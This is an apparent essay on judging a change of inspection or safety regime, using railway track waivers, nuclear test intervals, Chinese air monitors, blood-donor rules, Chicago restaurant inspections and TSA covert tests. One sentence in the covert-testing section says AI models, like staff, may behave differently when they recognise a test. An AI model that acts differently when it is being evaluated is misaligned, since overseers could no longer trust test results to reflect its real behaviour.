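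Government inspection changes too. Most of the inspectors in the pilot received promotions, which a department is unlikely to repeat in hundreds of plants, and The New Lede reports that USDA now has fewer staff to inspect slaughterhouses. The regime itself can also change before it becomes a rule. The pilot plants had to meet numerical standards for quality defects, but the 2012 proposal replaced those with a requirement to keep records showing that the birds were ready to cook.

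Staffing could matter even more in breast screening. The radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without the software. If hospitals adopt the new regime and employ fewer radiologists, the next generation will train with the software's risk scores and often without a second reader. The trial cannot show how many cancers radiologists trained this way will miss.

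## How is the old regime withdrawn in steps, and when does it come back?

Regulators can withdraw the old regime in steps, watch the results, and bring it back if the results are poor. The American track-inspection waiver of December 2025, for example, has an expiry date and a reversion trigger, which is a measured value at which the old regime must return. The U.S. Department of Transportation presented the waiver as expanded field testing, so the department expects the change itself to produce evidence about the new regime.

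### Seven years of tests

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration began approving test programmes in which freight railways measured track geometry automatically and made fewer visual inspections. Norfolk Southern's programme started in 2020 on about 1,042 miles of track in Virginia and neighbouring states. Automatic systems measured the main line at least three times a month, while visual inspections fell in stages from twice a week to twice a month. The rate of track defects fell almost fivefold, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. In BNSF's programme, geometry defects fell by 63% on the route between Los Angeles and Chicago.

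These results suggest that frequent measurement helps railways maintain track geometry. They are weak evidence about the effect of reducing visual inspections, because the railways increased measurement over the same period. Norfolk Southern also reported that its inspectors had found more defects in switches and similar trackwork, and argued that this was because they now had more time to inspect them. That is plausible, but inspectors would also find more defects if the switches were getting worse.

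BNSF received a waiver in January 2021 to extend its programme to more routes. Norfolk Southern applied for a waiver that March, and the agency refused it a year later. The agency accepted that the test had succeeded under its specific conditions, but wanted conclusive data showing that the railway could offset the risk of fewer visual inspections on its whole network. Norfolk Southern objected that the agency had earlier called the test line a "reasonable proxy" for that network. The agency also refused to expand BNSF's waiver. A federal appeals court found the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the technology.

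Several railways never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests. In October 2023 the agency could conclude only that automatic measurement had potential safety benefits and that wider use would allow a fuller assessment. The advisory group's review of track inspection ended in March 2024 without a consensus recommendation.

### What the waiver requires

The railways asked to inspect track visually twice a month. The agency allowed once a week, the most common frequency in the test programmes, and wanted to see weekly inspection demonstrated widely before considering further cuts. It will review the results after the first year, but it didn't specify in its letter what result would justify another cut.

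A railway must give 30 days' notice, list its routes, and supply the previous month's inspection records for each. It can't change the routes for a year, which stops it from improving its figures by dropping a bad route. Every month it reports its defects, missed inspections and derailments, and the agency publishes the reports with its own analysis. Every year it must also compare the state of the track with its state immediately before the change began.

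One month of earlier records is a weak baseline because track conditions vary with the seasons. According to BMWED (2026), the track workers' union, BNSF was still operating under an extension of its 2021 waiver in February 2026. On any routes that move from that waiver to the new one, the yearly comparison will therefore be between two reduced regimes.

The monthly report must also show how far the railway has actually cut visual inspections, for example from 2 a week to an average of 1.2. The agency points out that a railway that doesn't cut them produces no evidence that cutting them is safe. Norfolk Southern says it has kept both weekly inspections around Altoona, so even a year without derailments there would be no evidence that one a week is safe. Railways should also record why they made each inspection. Otherwise the agency can't exclude extra inspections, such as those made in hot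 weather, from the count.

After five years the old rule returns, unless the railways apply for an extension at least six months earlier and the agency agrees. An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the new regime, but it can also end a regime for reasons unrelated to safety. Older waivers let three commuter railways inspect track visually once a week. Two of these waivers expired in 2022, and by December 2025 the agency hadn't decided either railway's renewal request. The third, for the Long Island Rail Road, has no expiry date and is still in force.

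### A trigger that covers only geometry

The railway must resume twice-weekly visual inspection if the measuring vehicles find more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles, meaning those for which trains would have to drop at least two speed classes. It must calculate both rates by the Saturday after each measurement. Any resumed inspections start the next week and continue until both rates are back within the limits. The railways had proposed to revert only after two consecutive months above the limits.

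The rule is quick to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but its limits may be too loose to have any effect. In April 2026, before CSX joined the waiver, its vehicles found 60 geometry defects and one severe defect in 26,730 miles of testing, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). That is about 0.22 geometry defects and 0.004 severe defects per 100 miles. The geometry defect rate would have to rise ninefold to reach its limit, and the severe defect rate about 27-fold.

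Averaging can also hide a bad line. CSX has put all 40 of its subdivisions, or sections of line, into one reporting group. If CSX tested the same mileage on each and 39 of them stayed at 0.2 defects per 100 miles, the fortieth could reach 72 before the group's average exceeded 2.0. Union Pacific divided a shorter network into ten groups, which makes the trigger more sensitive. A group that exceeds a limit loses the waiver on all its lines, which gives railways one reason to prefer small groups.

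The rates also depend on how often the vehicles run. Suppose two railways each have 100 miles of track that develop six defects a month. The first tests once, at the end of the month, and finds all six, a rate of 6.0 defects per 100 miles tested. The second tests six times, making prompt repairs after each test, and also finds six defects, but in 600 miles of testing, a rate of 1.0. The second railway deserves some credit for finding its defects sooner, but its track is deteriorating just as fast.

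A more serious weakness is that the trigger for bringing back the old regime depends on what the new regime's vehicles find, and they can't detect most of what inspectors look for. Rotten ties may eventually let the rails spread far enough for a vehicle to detect, but a loose part in a switch may not affect the geometry at all. Even some geometry defects appear not to count toward the trigger. In BNSF's baseline data, BMWED counted at least 42 severe geometry defects found by inspectors and only 10 found by the vehicles. The limits apply to what the vehicles find, so the 42 would not have counted.

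The remedy doesn't fit the trigger very well either. CSX's inspectors found no geometry defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection that April, so a second weekly inspection would do little there to find bad geometry. It works mainly as a penalty that gives the railway a reason to maintain its track. If broken ties became more common, no automatic rule would restore the second inspection. The agency could still pause the waiver on its own judgement, for instance after derailments or if its inspectors' reports differed greatly from the railway's. The monthly reports include the defects that railway inspectors find by eye, so the agency has the data to set a second trigger for those.

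### The first months

Union Pacific began on 29 March 2026 with about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on its southern lines on 5 April and scheduled its northern ones for 5 July, making about 23,900 miles in all. CSX gave 1 July as its start date, for about 4,500 miles, and Norfolk Southern came under the waiver in August. The union says that Union Pacific and BNSF did cut visual inspections to one a week where the waiver had taken effect. It compiled these figures from the railways' reports:

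| | Defects found by inspectors | Of which geometry | Defects found by vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, before | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | not given | 90 |

Inspectors found far more defects than the vehicles did, which supports the union's claim that vehicles can't replace inspectors. The cut in inspections matters because it delays the discovery of these defects, though weekly inspections continue and most of the defects would probably still be found under the new regime.

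That delay hardly affects the monthly totals. A broken tie stays broken until somebody finds it, so inspectors who come half as often find about twice as many new defects on each visit. Union Pacific's figures fit this pattern: inspectors found about 610 defects in the first month of reduced inspection, compared with 645 before. If inspections are T days apart and each has a chance s of noticing a given defect, the defect waits on average

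T × (1/s − 1/2) days.

With s at 50%, the wait rises from about 5 days under the old schedule to 10.5 days under the new one. A regulator who watched only the number of findings would miss this change. The monthly reports also record defect size, and a rise in the share of defects that are already severe when inspectors find them would be a better warning.

The first reports also show gaps in coverage. BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested and Union Pacific more than 100, according to BMWED (2026). At CSX, inspectors sent to verify the vehicles' findings in April could not find 33% of them. Some may have been false alarms, and others real defects that appear only under the weight of a train. Measuring unloaded track by hand would be a poor reference standard for such defects.

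### The dispute over fewer inspections

Railways have always been allowed to run as many track-measuring vehicles as they like. The waiver only lets them do fewer visual inspections, so the unions see it as a way to cut staff. In *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025), a union official called the waiver a business decision that does nothing for safety.

The railways answer that fewer routine inspections improve the whole regime. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator, told FreightWaves that railways can't justify the cost of automatic measurement if they have to keep paying for the old inspections. Brad Kerchof, a former head of research at Norfolk Southern, said that as an inspector he would rather spend less time riding the line to satisfy a rule and more time on his problem spots. He agreed with the union that the machines miss washouts, loose joints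 and many faults in switches, but thought inspectors who know their line could find these on fewer visits.

Kerchof also worried that a railway inspecting twice a month could give one inspector the territory of four and dismiss the other three. It might then have too few people to check the track after a flood. The safety case therefore depends on staffing, but the waiver doesn't set a minimum number of inspectors or require the railway to report how many it employs.

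Congress may end the experiment early. Titus (*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada*, 2026) proposed requiring two visual inspections a week on main lines above the slowest speed classes. The House transport committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 31 in May 2026 as part of a larger transport bill (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). Aued (*Wednesday's Headlines Missed an Opportunity*, 2026) wrote that the full House could vote within weeks, but campaigners were still petitioning against a transport bill in November.

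The amendment would also require automatic measurement, but only three or four times a year on many busy lines, compared with monthly under the waiver. It would forbid any waiver from a wide range of rail safety rules if the alternative method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that those rules recognise as unsafe. Visual inspection could not meet that standard either, if it is read literally. The ban would protect the public from bad changes but make it very hard to learn whether a particular change is one of them.

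The railways' trade association opposes writing operating rules into law. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, its president noted that accidents caused by track fell to a record low in 2025. The new waiver had not yet reduced any inspections, so the record is not evidence for the waiver and could equally support keeping both methods.

### Longer intervals between nuclear tests

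Operators of American nuclear plants regularly test equipment that normally stands idle, such as emergency pumps. The intervals between tests used to be part of a plant's licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published a method for changing them in its guide NEI 04-10, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted in 2007. Operators who adopt this method can lengthen many intervals without asking the Commission each time. Longer intervals can improve safety, because testing wears out equipment and may take it out of service.

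The operator first estimates the added risk. Suppose a pump fails unnoticed at a rate of λ = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, and the operator tests it every T years. A failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the pump is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time. This is about 0.08% with monthly tests and 0.25% with quarterly ones. If the plant would suffer core damage once in 10,000 years with the pump out of action, switching from monthly to quarterly tests adds a risk of about 1.7 in 10 million a year.

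The method allows a single change to raise the risk of core damage by at most about 1 in a million a year, and all the changes together by at most 1 in 100,000. The combined limit guards against many small increases accumulating. A panel of the plant's own specialists also considers what the risk model leaves out, such as past test results and the manufacturer's advice. The waiver letter contains no comparable estimate of how much longer defects will stay in the track, or how many derailments might follow.

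After the change, the operator monitors the equipment. If it performs worse, the operator must reassess the test interval and may have to return to a shorter one. This monitoring checks an important assumption in the estimate, that pumps don't fail more often when tested less often. The test is the same as before, so it can still detect the same faults. The railway waiver could work this way too, since the weekly visual inspections continue, but its trigger doesn't depend on their findings.

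Under the nuclear programme, operators could take years to confirm even a doubling of the failure rate. Across 100 such pumps, they would expect six failures in three years, or 12 if the true rate doubled. Shortening an interval also depends on the judgement of plant staff, who may explain away bad results. A published number, like the railways' 2.0, makes that harder.

### Keeping a random sample on the old regime

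A regulator can also keep the old regime permanently at some sites, say a tenth of them chosen at random, as a control group. The railways already have lines outside the waiver, but they chose which lines to include, so the lines left out may differ in traffic or condition.

On the railways, the agency would randomly assign each inspector's whole territory to one schedule, because an inspector working under both could carry habits from one to the other. Both groups would keep the monthly measurement, so that they differed only in visual inspection. Routine findings would be nearly useless for the comparison, since inspections under the two schedules turn up about the same number of defects. The agency would instead have to send its own inspectors to walk randomly chosen miles in both groups and count the defects present that day.

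BNSF's baseline figures give a rough idea of how much walking this would take. Its inspectors found about 0.3 defects per mile in a month, or 0.01 a day. If each defect goes undiscovered for 5 days under the old regime and 10.5 under the new one, 500 miles of track should contain about 26 undiscovered defects under the old regime and 52 under the new. If defects occur independently, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Defects that routine inspectors never notice would be present in both groups and make the gap harder to detect, so the agency might need to walk more than 500 miles in each group.

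The same count would help settle the argument between the railways and the unions. If inspectors use their spare time to check trouble spots more closely, there should be fewer than 52 defects on the new regime's track, perhaps no more than on the old regime's. If the railways dismiss inspectors, there may be more.

Keeping a tenth of the territories on the old schedule would cost the railways about a tenth of what they save on inspections, and it would add work for the agency. Some towns would also get more inspection than others, though this already happens, and the railways currently choose which towns get more. The agency would need to check that the sampled territories received two careful inspections a week, because a railway that wants further cuts benefits if the old regime looks no better than the new one.

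A sample that lasted only five years would be cheaper, but its results would go out of date as trains get heavier and measuring vehicles change. A permanent sample would also serve as the fixed baseline that keeps small losses from adding up. If the railways ask again for two visual inspections a month, the agency could compare that schedule directly with two a week.

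## What can be learned by looking back after the switch?

A regulator that keeps no sites on the old regime has to judge the new one by comparing records from before and after the switch. This costs little and can cover a whole country, but the analyst has to assume what would have happened if the old regime had continued.

### Three designs

Suppose that some factories change their inspection regime and others keep the old one. Both groups record their injuries each year.

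| | Three years before | Two years before | Last year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that changed | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Factories that did not | 12 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the 10 and the 9 in the top row. It assumes that without the change there would have been 10 injuries again, so the estimate is that the new regime prevented one. The assumption is right only if nothing else that affects injuries changed.

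An interrupted time series uses the whole top row. The analyst fits a line to the earlier results, extends it past the switch, and looks for a break:

harm = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T)

Data from before and after the switch can be used to estimate the old trend in injuries, any sudden jump at the switch, and any change in the trend afterwards. Suppose injuries were already falling by one a year, and that trend predicts 9 injuries for a year after the switch. If 9 are recorded, the new regime appears to have had no effect. This comparison assumes that the old trend would have continued without the switch.

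Difference-in-differences uses the unchanged factories to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their injuries fell from 10 to 7, so the analyst expects the same at the changed factories, where they fell only to 9:

(9 − 10) − (7 − 10) = +2

The change is therefore associated with 2 more injuries than expected, even though injuries fell. This comparison assumes that injuries in both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched. That is easier to believe because injuries in the two groups followed the same trend in the three earlier years, but they could still have diverged in the fourth for a reason unrelated to inspection. The comparison also assumes that the switch did not affect the unchanged factories. If inspectors freed from the changed factories went to work at the others, injuries there might fall because of the new regime, which would make the regime look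 worse than it was.

With numbers this small, the 2 extra injuries could easily be due to chance. If injuries occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about 10 fewer to 14 more. With a hundred times as many injuries in the same pattern, there would be 200 extra, with an interval from about 82 to 318.

The choice of scale can also matter when the two groups start at different levels. Suppose injuries fall from 20 to 15 at the changed factories and from 10 to 7 at the others. The changed factories did better in absolute terms, with a fall of 5 against 3, but worse in proportion, with a fall of 25% against 30%. The analyst can't tell from the data which scale is right, and so needs some other reason for choosing one.

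### A yardstick that stays the same

All three designs subtract one measurement from another, so a change in how people measure harm looks like a change in the harm itself. If the new regime's inspectors also record injuries and miss one in ten, they will record only 9 injuries for every 10 that occur. Adding a comparison with factories that kept the old regime doesn't fix this, because the inspectors there still record every injury.

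The analyst therefore needs a measure that did not change with the regime, such as hospital admissions rather than inspectors' reports. It can be less accurate than a reference standard, as long as its errors stay the same across the switch. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still measures a rise in temperature correctly.

### Chinese air monitors

Local environmental bureaus in China used to collect readings from air monitors and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting pollution targets, so they had a reason to report clean air. From 2012 the government automated the network, and stations began sending their readings in real time. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same. The new regime mainly removed the chance to omit or alter readings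 before they reached the central government.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after cities automated their monitoring. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. It looked for a jump on the day each city switched, using regression discontinuity, a form of interrupted time series that focuses on the period around a change. The jump was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation.

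The comparison was a satellite measure of how much sunlight airborne particles block. After adjustment for season and weather, it showed no jump. Pollution readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump either. Since the air had not suddenly become dirtier, the old regime must have been under-reporting. The satellite measure is a rough guide to air at ground level, but there was no reason for its errors to change when a city changed how it reported.

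Greenstone and colleagues also checked other explanations for the jump in reported PM10. The new regime required 20 hours of data for a daily PM10 figure instead of 12, but this did not account for the jump. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. That fits deliberate under-reporting of PM10, because the index used to judge officials was determined by PM10 more than 90% of the time.

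The effect of season was harder to rule out. Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a time of year when pollution was falling, which would have hidden the jump. Among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, but their deadlines fell on 1 January, in the most polluted part of the year. To account for this, a difference-in-differences analysis compared cities that switched on 1 January 2013 with cities that waited until 1 January 2014, since both groups went through the same winter. Reported PM10 in the automated cities stayed roughly 24% to 32% higher over the following year.

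As in the Gujarat trial, reported and actual pollution moved in opposite directions. Reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013, while the satellite measure trended downward. Because satellite readings covered the periods before and after the switch, the researchers could also estimate what accurate reports would have shown before it. They trained a neural network on the later relationship between PM10, satellite readings and weather, then applied it to the earlier years. Its estimates averaged 29% above the figures the cities had reported. They are reliable only if the relationship was the same before automation.

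### Blood donors

American blood centres ask donors about recent HIV risks and turn some away, and laboratories then test all donated blood for the virus. Since 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has loosened the questions three times while laboratory testing continued, so the test results can be used to assess the effect of those changes.

For 30 years the rules barred blood donation by any man who had ever had sex with a man, according to ContagionLive's *First-Time Blood Donors* (2020). In 2015 the FDA recommended that these men wait 12 months after their last sexual contact with a man, and in April 2020 it reduced the wait to three months. *From Policy to Practice* (Wachter, 2026) reports that in 2023 the FDA recommended asking all donors the same questions about their behaviour.

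Donor screening tests detect established infections well but miss those from the last few days. The risk to patients therefore depends more on incidence, the rate of new infections among donors, than on prevalence, the share of donations that test positive. Researchers estimate the remaining risk by multiplying incidence by the length of time a new infection stays undetectable.

*HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors and transfusion risk* (2020) compared incidence in the 15 months before the first change with incidence in the two years after it. The rates are per 100,000 person-years, where one person-year is one donor followed for one year.

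| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections among first-time donors | 2.62 (1.53 to 3.93) | 2.85 (1.96 to 3.93) |
| Infections passed on, per million transfusions | 0.32 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.65) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the figures imply a window of about four and a half days in which an infection can't be detected. The study reported no significant increase, which is weak evidence by itself. Among men, the difference in incidence was 0.93, with an interval from −1.74 to 3.58. The upper end is larger than the whole rate for first-time donors before the change, so the study can't rule out a large relative increase. The evidence looks much better in absolute terms, because even the upper estimate after the change is 0.65 infections per million transfusions, or about one in 1.5 million. A regulator could have accepted the new rule if it required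 a risk of at most one in a million, but not if it needed to rule out a rise in incidence of more than 20%.

This before-and-after comparison could have used female donors as a control group, because the rule affected their eligibility much less. If incidence had risen among men but not women, the rule would have been a more likely cause than a general rise in HIV.

HIV incidence among donors fell after the second change. *HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors* (Belov, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) covered 2015 to 2023. The rate among these donors fell from 2.82 under the 12-month rule to 1.88 under the three-month rule, a statistically significant drop, according to the review *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The review also includes an analysis of first-time and repeat donors combined, in which the rate fell from 2.22 to 1.03 and the estimated risk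 from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations. That analysis drew on 43 million donations, according to AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025).

The wait was shortened just as COVID-19 arrived, so the data can't show that the shorter wait made blood safer. *Changes in transfusion-transmissible infection prevalence and demographics among US blood donors*, by Conti, Notari and colleagues, compared the two years before the pandemic with its first two years. Women, white people, over-40s and repeat donors gave a larger share of the blood during the pandemic. HIV prevalence fell, but after adjustment for who was donating, the odds that a donor had HIV did not differ between the two periods. The 43-million-donation study could not adjust for outside events either. The results are good evidence that the blood supply did not become more dangerous, but they don't isolate the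 effect of the three-month rule. Brazil also found no rise in HIV incidence after moving to individual questions, according to AABB's *Brazilian Data Confirm IDA Not Associated With Increased HIV Risk* (2025), but its data are of limited use here because it made the change in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

The newest American results concern the third change and compare 15 months before it with 15 months after, using about 18 million donations from four large collectors. AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025) reports that HIV and hepatitis B remained stable overall and that hepatitis C fell slightly, although HIV prevalence rose slightly in several subgroups, including donors aged 25 to 54. Syphilis rose 28%, from 35.43 to 45.20 per 100,000 donations. The presenter attributed this to the national rise in syphilis. That is plausible,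 since Saifee and colleagues describe a rise among Red Cross donors between 2013 and 2023, but only comparing the new figures with that earlier trend could show whether the increase sped up after the switch. These are early results on prevalence, and the incidence estimates, which matter more for patients, were still to come.

AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) reports that HIV-positive first-time donors had, on average, been infected less recently after the rules were loosened than before. One fear was that looser rules would lead people to donate to get an HIV test soon after a risky encounter, when the laboratory is most likely to miss an infection. In that case, HIV-positive donors should on average have been infected more recently. This comparison is useful because it tests a specific way the new rules might have caused harm, and a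 general decline in HIV cannot so easily explain the result.

Even measured HIV incidence among donors may become less reliable over time. Lenacapavir, an injection approved in 2025 that protects against HIV for up to six months, belongs to a class of drugs that can make early infection harder to detect. Blood centres now turn away donors for two years after their last dose. If some of them donate anyway, measured incidence could fall because the tests miss more infections.

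### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. In 2015 its health department began using a statistical model to decide which establishments to visit first. The model was meant to change only the order of routine visits, so that inspectors would reach the riskiest kitchens sooner.

The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* describes the simulation that provided the evidence for the change. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found critical violations at 258. Analysts then used the model to reorder the same visits and worked out when inspectors would have found each violation. Inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of their visits, and would have found 178 (69%) in the model's order. On average, they would have found the violations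 about 7.5 days earlier.

No inspector followed the model's order during those two months, whereas in a real pilot they would have. Yet Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* called the exercise a "recently completed pilot program" and reported that Chicago had been able to find violations seven days earlier.

The simulation's strengths were that the analysts built the model on older inspections and tested it on these later ones, and that it avoided the problem of selective labels because inspectors had visited every establishment in the test. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports an average gain of 7.438 days, with a standard deviation of 25.156. Across 258 establishments, that gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 to 10.5 days for the average, so chance is not the main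 concern. The spread also means that many violations would have been found later than they actually were, perhaps 38% of them if the gains followed a bell curve.

The larger problem is that the simulation assumes a restaurant with a violation on one day would have had it on any other day in the two months. If a refrigerator broke on 20 October, an inspector who came on 5 September would have passed the restaurant and might not have returned for months. Kannan and colleagues found that violations involving food temperature were more common in summer, and in a sample of 51 restaurant chains these violations rose with the monthly temperature. The simulation also assumes that any inspector would have reached the same verdict.

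That second assumption is doubtful because Chicago's inspectors cited violations at very different rates. The city had sorted them into six groups, which cited critical violations in anywhere from 2.4% to 40.6% of their inspections. The group with the highest rate may have been the strictest, or it may have had the worst restaurants. The model's most influential predictor was which group had made the previous visit. A previous visit from the group with the highest rate multiplied the predicted odds of a violation by 4.7, while a critical violation at the previous visit multiplied them by only about 1.5. The model may therefore have been partly predicting which restaurants get strict inspectors.

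Kannan and colleagues then looked at what happened after 2015, using about 50,000 routine inspections and 17,000 made in response to complaints. The model did not schedule the complaint inspections, so they serve as a rough comparison group, like the unchanged factories. If the model were helping inspectors catch problems sooner, complaint inspections should have found violations no more often than before, and perhaps less often. But the share of inspections that found critical violations rose in both groups. Better training may have made inspectors stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed. City officials suggested the rise could reflect changes made after feedback from the state health department. Kannan and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the model had helped.

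The share of inspections that find a violation is a poor measure of this change because inspectors still visit every restaurant. A better order should reveal violations earlier without greatly raising their number. A more direct test would be to check whether inspectors now find a larger share of violations in the first half of each inspection cycle than they did before 2015. The city keeps its cycle dates secret so that restaurants can't prepare, but its own staff could run this test. They would have to allow for inspectors who look harder on early visits because they guess that those kitchens are risky.

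### Where these comparisons go wrong

No statistical method can separate the effects of two changes that reach every site on the same day. A new food code further complicated Chicago's comparison in July 2018 by replacing the old violation categories. Kannan and colleagues left out all later inspections because a change in citations could have come from the new definitions.

The last months of the old regime can also be a misleading baseline. In China, 49 of the 123 cities reported no PM10 figures for more than two months before the switch, in some cases because they were installing and testing equipment for other pollutants. Elsewhere, inspectors may lose interest in a regime they know is ending. Regulators are more likely to replace a regime after a bad year. Suppose a regime averages 10 accidents a year and the regulator replaces it after a year with 14. If accidents return to 10 the next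 year, the new regime appears to have prevented 4 even if it had no effect. A baseline of several years reduces this error.

Some harms appear only after the comparison has ended. A 15-month study of blood donors can measure infections at donation, but neglected corrosion in a pipe may take a decade to cause a leak. Difference-in-differences is especially vulnerable because the unchanged sites often switch before the harm appears. China's first group of cities to automate had a comparison group for only one year before the second group automated too.

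Analysts can also choose the comparison after seeing the data. The jump in Chinese PM10 was 28 micrograms in the first group of cities, 65 in the second, 57 in those that switched on their deadline and 35 overall. All four figures support the same conclusion, but an analyst could pick one that made the jump look large or small. The choice can also produce an apparent effect where there is none. An analyst with five measures of harm, two possible comparison groups and two time periods has 20 comparisons to pick from. If these were independent and there were no true effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was statistically significant by luck. The comparisons usually overlap, which lowers that chance, but it remains well above the 5% a reader would assume. The small HIV increases in subgroups of blood donors are therefore worth checking in new data, but some subgroups would probably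 show increases even if the new questions had no effect.

### Writing down the comparison first

The remedy is to publish a plan for the comparison before the switch. The plan should specify the measure of harm, the benchmark, the comparison sites, the periods before and after the switch, the scale, the margin, how to handle missing data and when to report. In Chicago, such a plan might have required analysts to compare the share of critical violations found in the first half of each cycle over the two years before and the two years after the switch, and to count the model as a success only if that share rose by at least 7 percentage points. Analysts could still try other comparisons later if they labelled them as unplanned.

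The plan should also include a forecast, so that it can be tested against later data. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a review of models of blood-donor rules, recommends modelling before a change and observation afterwards.

Some of the work has to happen while the old regime is still running. The American blood monitoring system started collecting data in September 2015, before blood centres adopted the 12-month rule in 2016, so researchers had a baseline. A regulator can also stagger the switch, as China did, so that the sites still waiting provide a comparison. China began with its key polluting cities, which made the early and late groups less alike than they might have been. Choosing the order by lot would cost little more and make it much easier to believe that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch.

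## How is a regime judged when failures are rare or hidden?

Accidents are often too rare to show whether a new regime is worse than the old one. Suppose a certain kind of railway accident happens once in ten years on average, and a new inspection regime doubles that rate. There would still be a 37% chance of no accidents in the first five years, compared with 61% if the rate had stayed the same. Five years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the new regime is as safe as the old one.

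### What a clean record can show

A clean record does set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, then n trials in a row will all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so showing the same thing would take about 4,700 trials.

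A hundred nuclear reactors that run for 25 years without a meltdown accumulate 2,500 reactor-years. That record is consistent with a meltdown every 830 reactor-years. To show that meltdowns happen less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the same reactors would have to run for 300 years without one.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If only half the failures are noticed, 300 apparently clean trials count as 150, and the limit rises to 2%.

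### Planting problems on purpose

In a seeded test, a tester plants problems and checks whether the regime finds them. The tester knows which problems were planted, so doesn't need a separate reference standard, and can plant as many as the comparison requires. In the earlier railway example, planting the 757 defects needed on a disused line would be much quicker than finding that many among 15,000 sections of working track.

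Laboratories routinely take seeded tests. An organiser sends each laboratory a proficiency sample whose contents the organiser knows, then compares the reported result with the true one, as happens with lead audit samples under the air-quality rules. A laboratory that recognises the sample may give it to its best technician and run it twice. The result then reflects the laboratory's best work, which may be better than its routine work. Organisers can avoid this by disguising the sample as a routine one.

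GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) describes covert tests at American airports, in which Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inspectors try to get threat objects past passenger and baggage screening. TSA also projects images of fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray pictures of real bags, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

HSToday reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 covert tests in one series. If the tests were independent and typical, the true detection rate was between 1% and 12%. Seventy tests were enough to show that the checkpoints performed badly because failure was so common. If the screeners had passed all 70, they could still have been missing 4% of threats.

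FEDweek reports that GAO has questioned the value of covert test results for assessing screeners. One general weakness of covert tests is that staff, like AI models, may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A more basic limit is that testers can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of. Suppose screeners detect 90% of weapons of the kinds that testers plant and 20% of weapons of a kind that no tester has thought of. If 30% of real attackers carry the second kind and the rest carry the first, the true detection rate is 69%, but the tests will keep showing 90%. Attackers who learn what the testers plant can choose something else, and the true rate will then fall further. Track defects don't adapt, so a seeded test of a railway regime should stay valid for longer.

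### Layers that TSA tested one at a time

In 2011, TSA began offering quicker screening to passengers it had judged low-risk before they reached the airport. These passengers could keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. In November 2012, a programme called Managed Inclusion extended the quicker screening to passengers TSA had not cleared in advance. A random procedure selected them, officers watched them for suspicious behaviour, and either dogs or trace detectors checked them for explosives.

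TSA tested the layers individually and concluded that each one was effective. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014) found that TSA had not tested them together. TSA planned to start doing so in October 2014 but could not produce a plan showing how or where it would run the tests, or how it would choose the airports. According to GAO, TSA estimated that the work could take 12 to 18 months. By then the new regime would have been in use for about three years.

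Good results for each layer don't show how well the layers work together. Suppose the officers and the dogs each stop 80% of people carrying explosives. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If the attackers careful enough to fool the officers also fool the dogs, together they miss 20%. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases. Officers may also relax when they know a dog has already checked the queue. Regulators would still need to compare even a 4% miss rate with the rate for the standard screening these passengers would otherwise have received.

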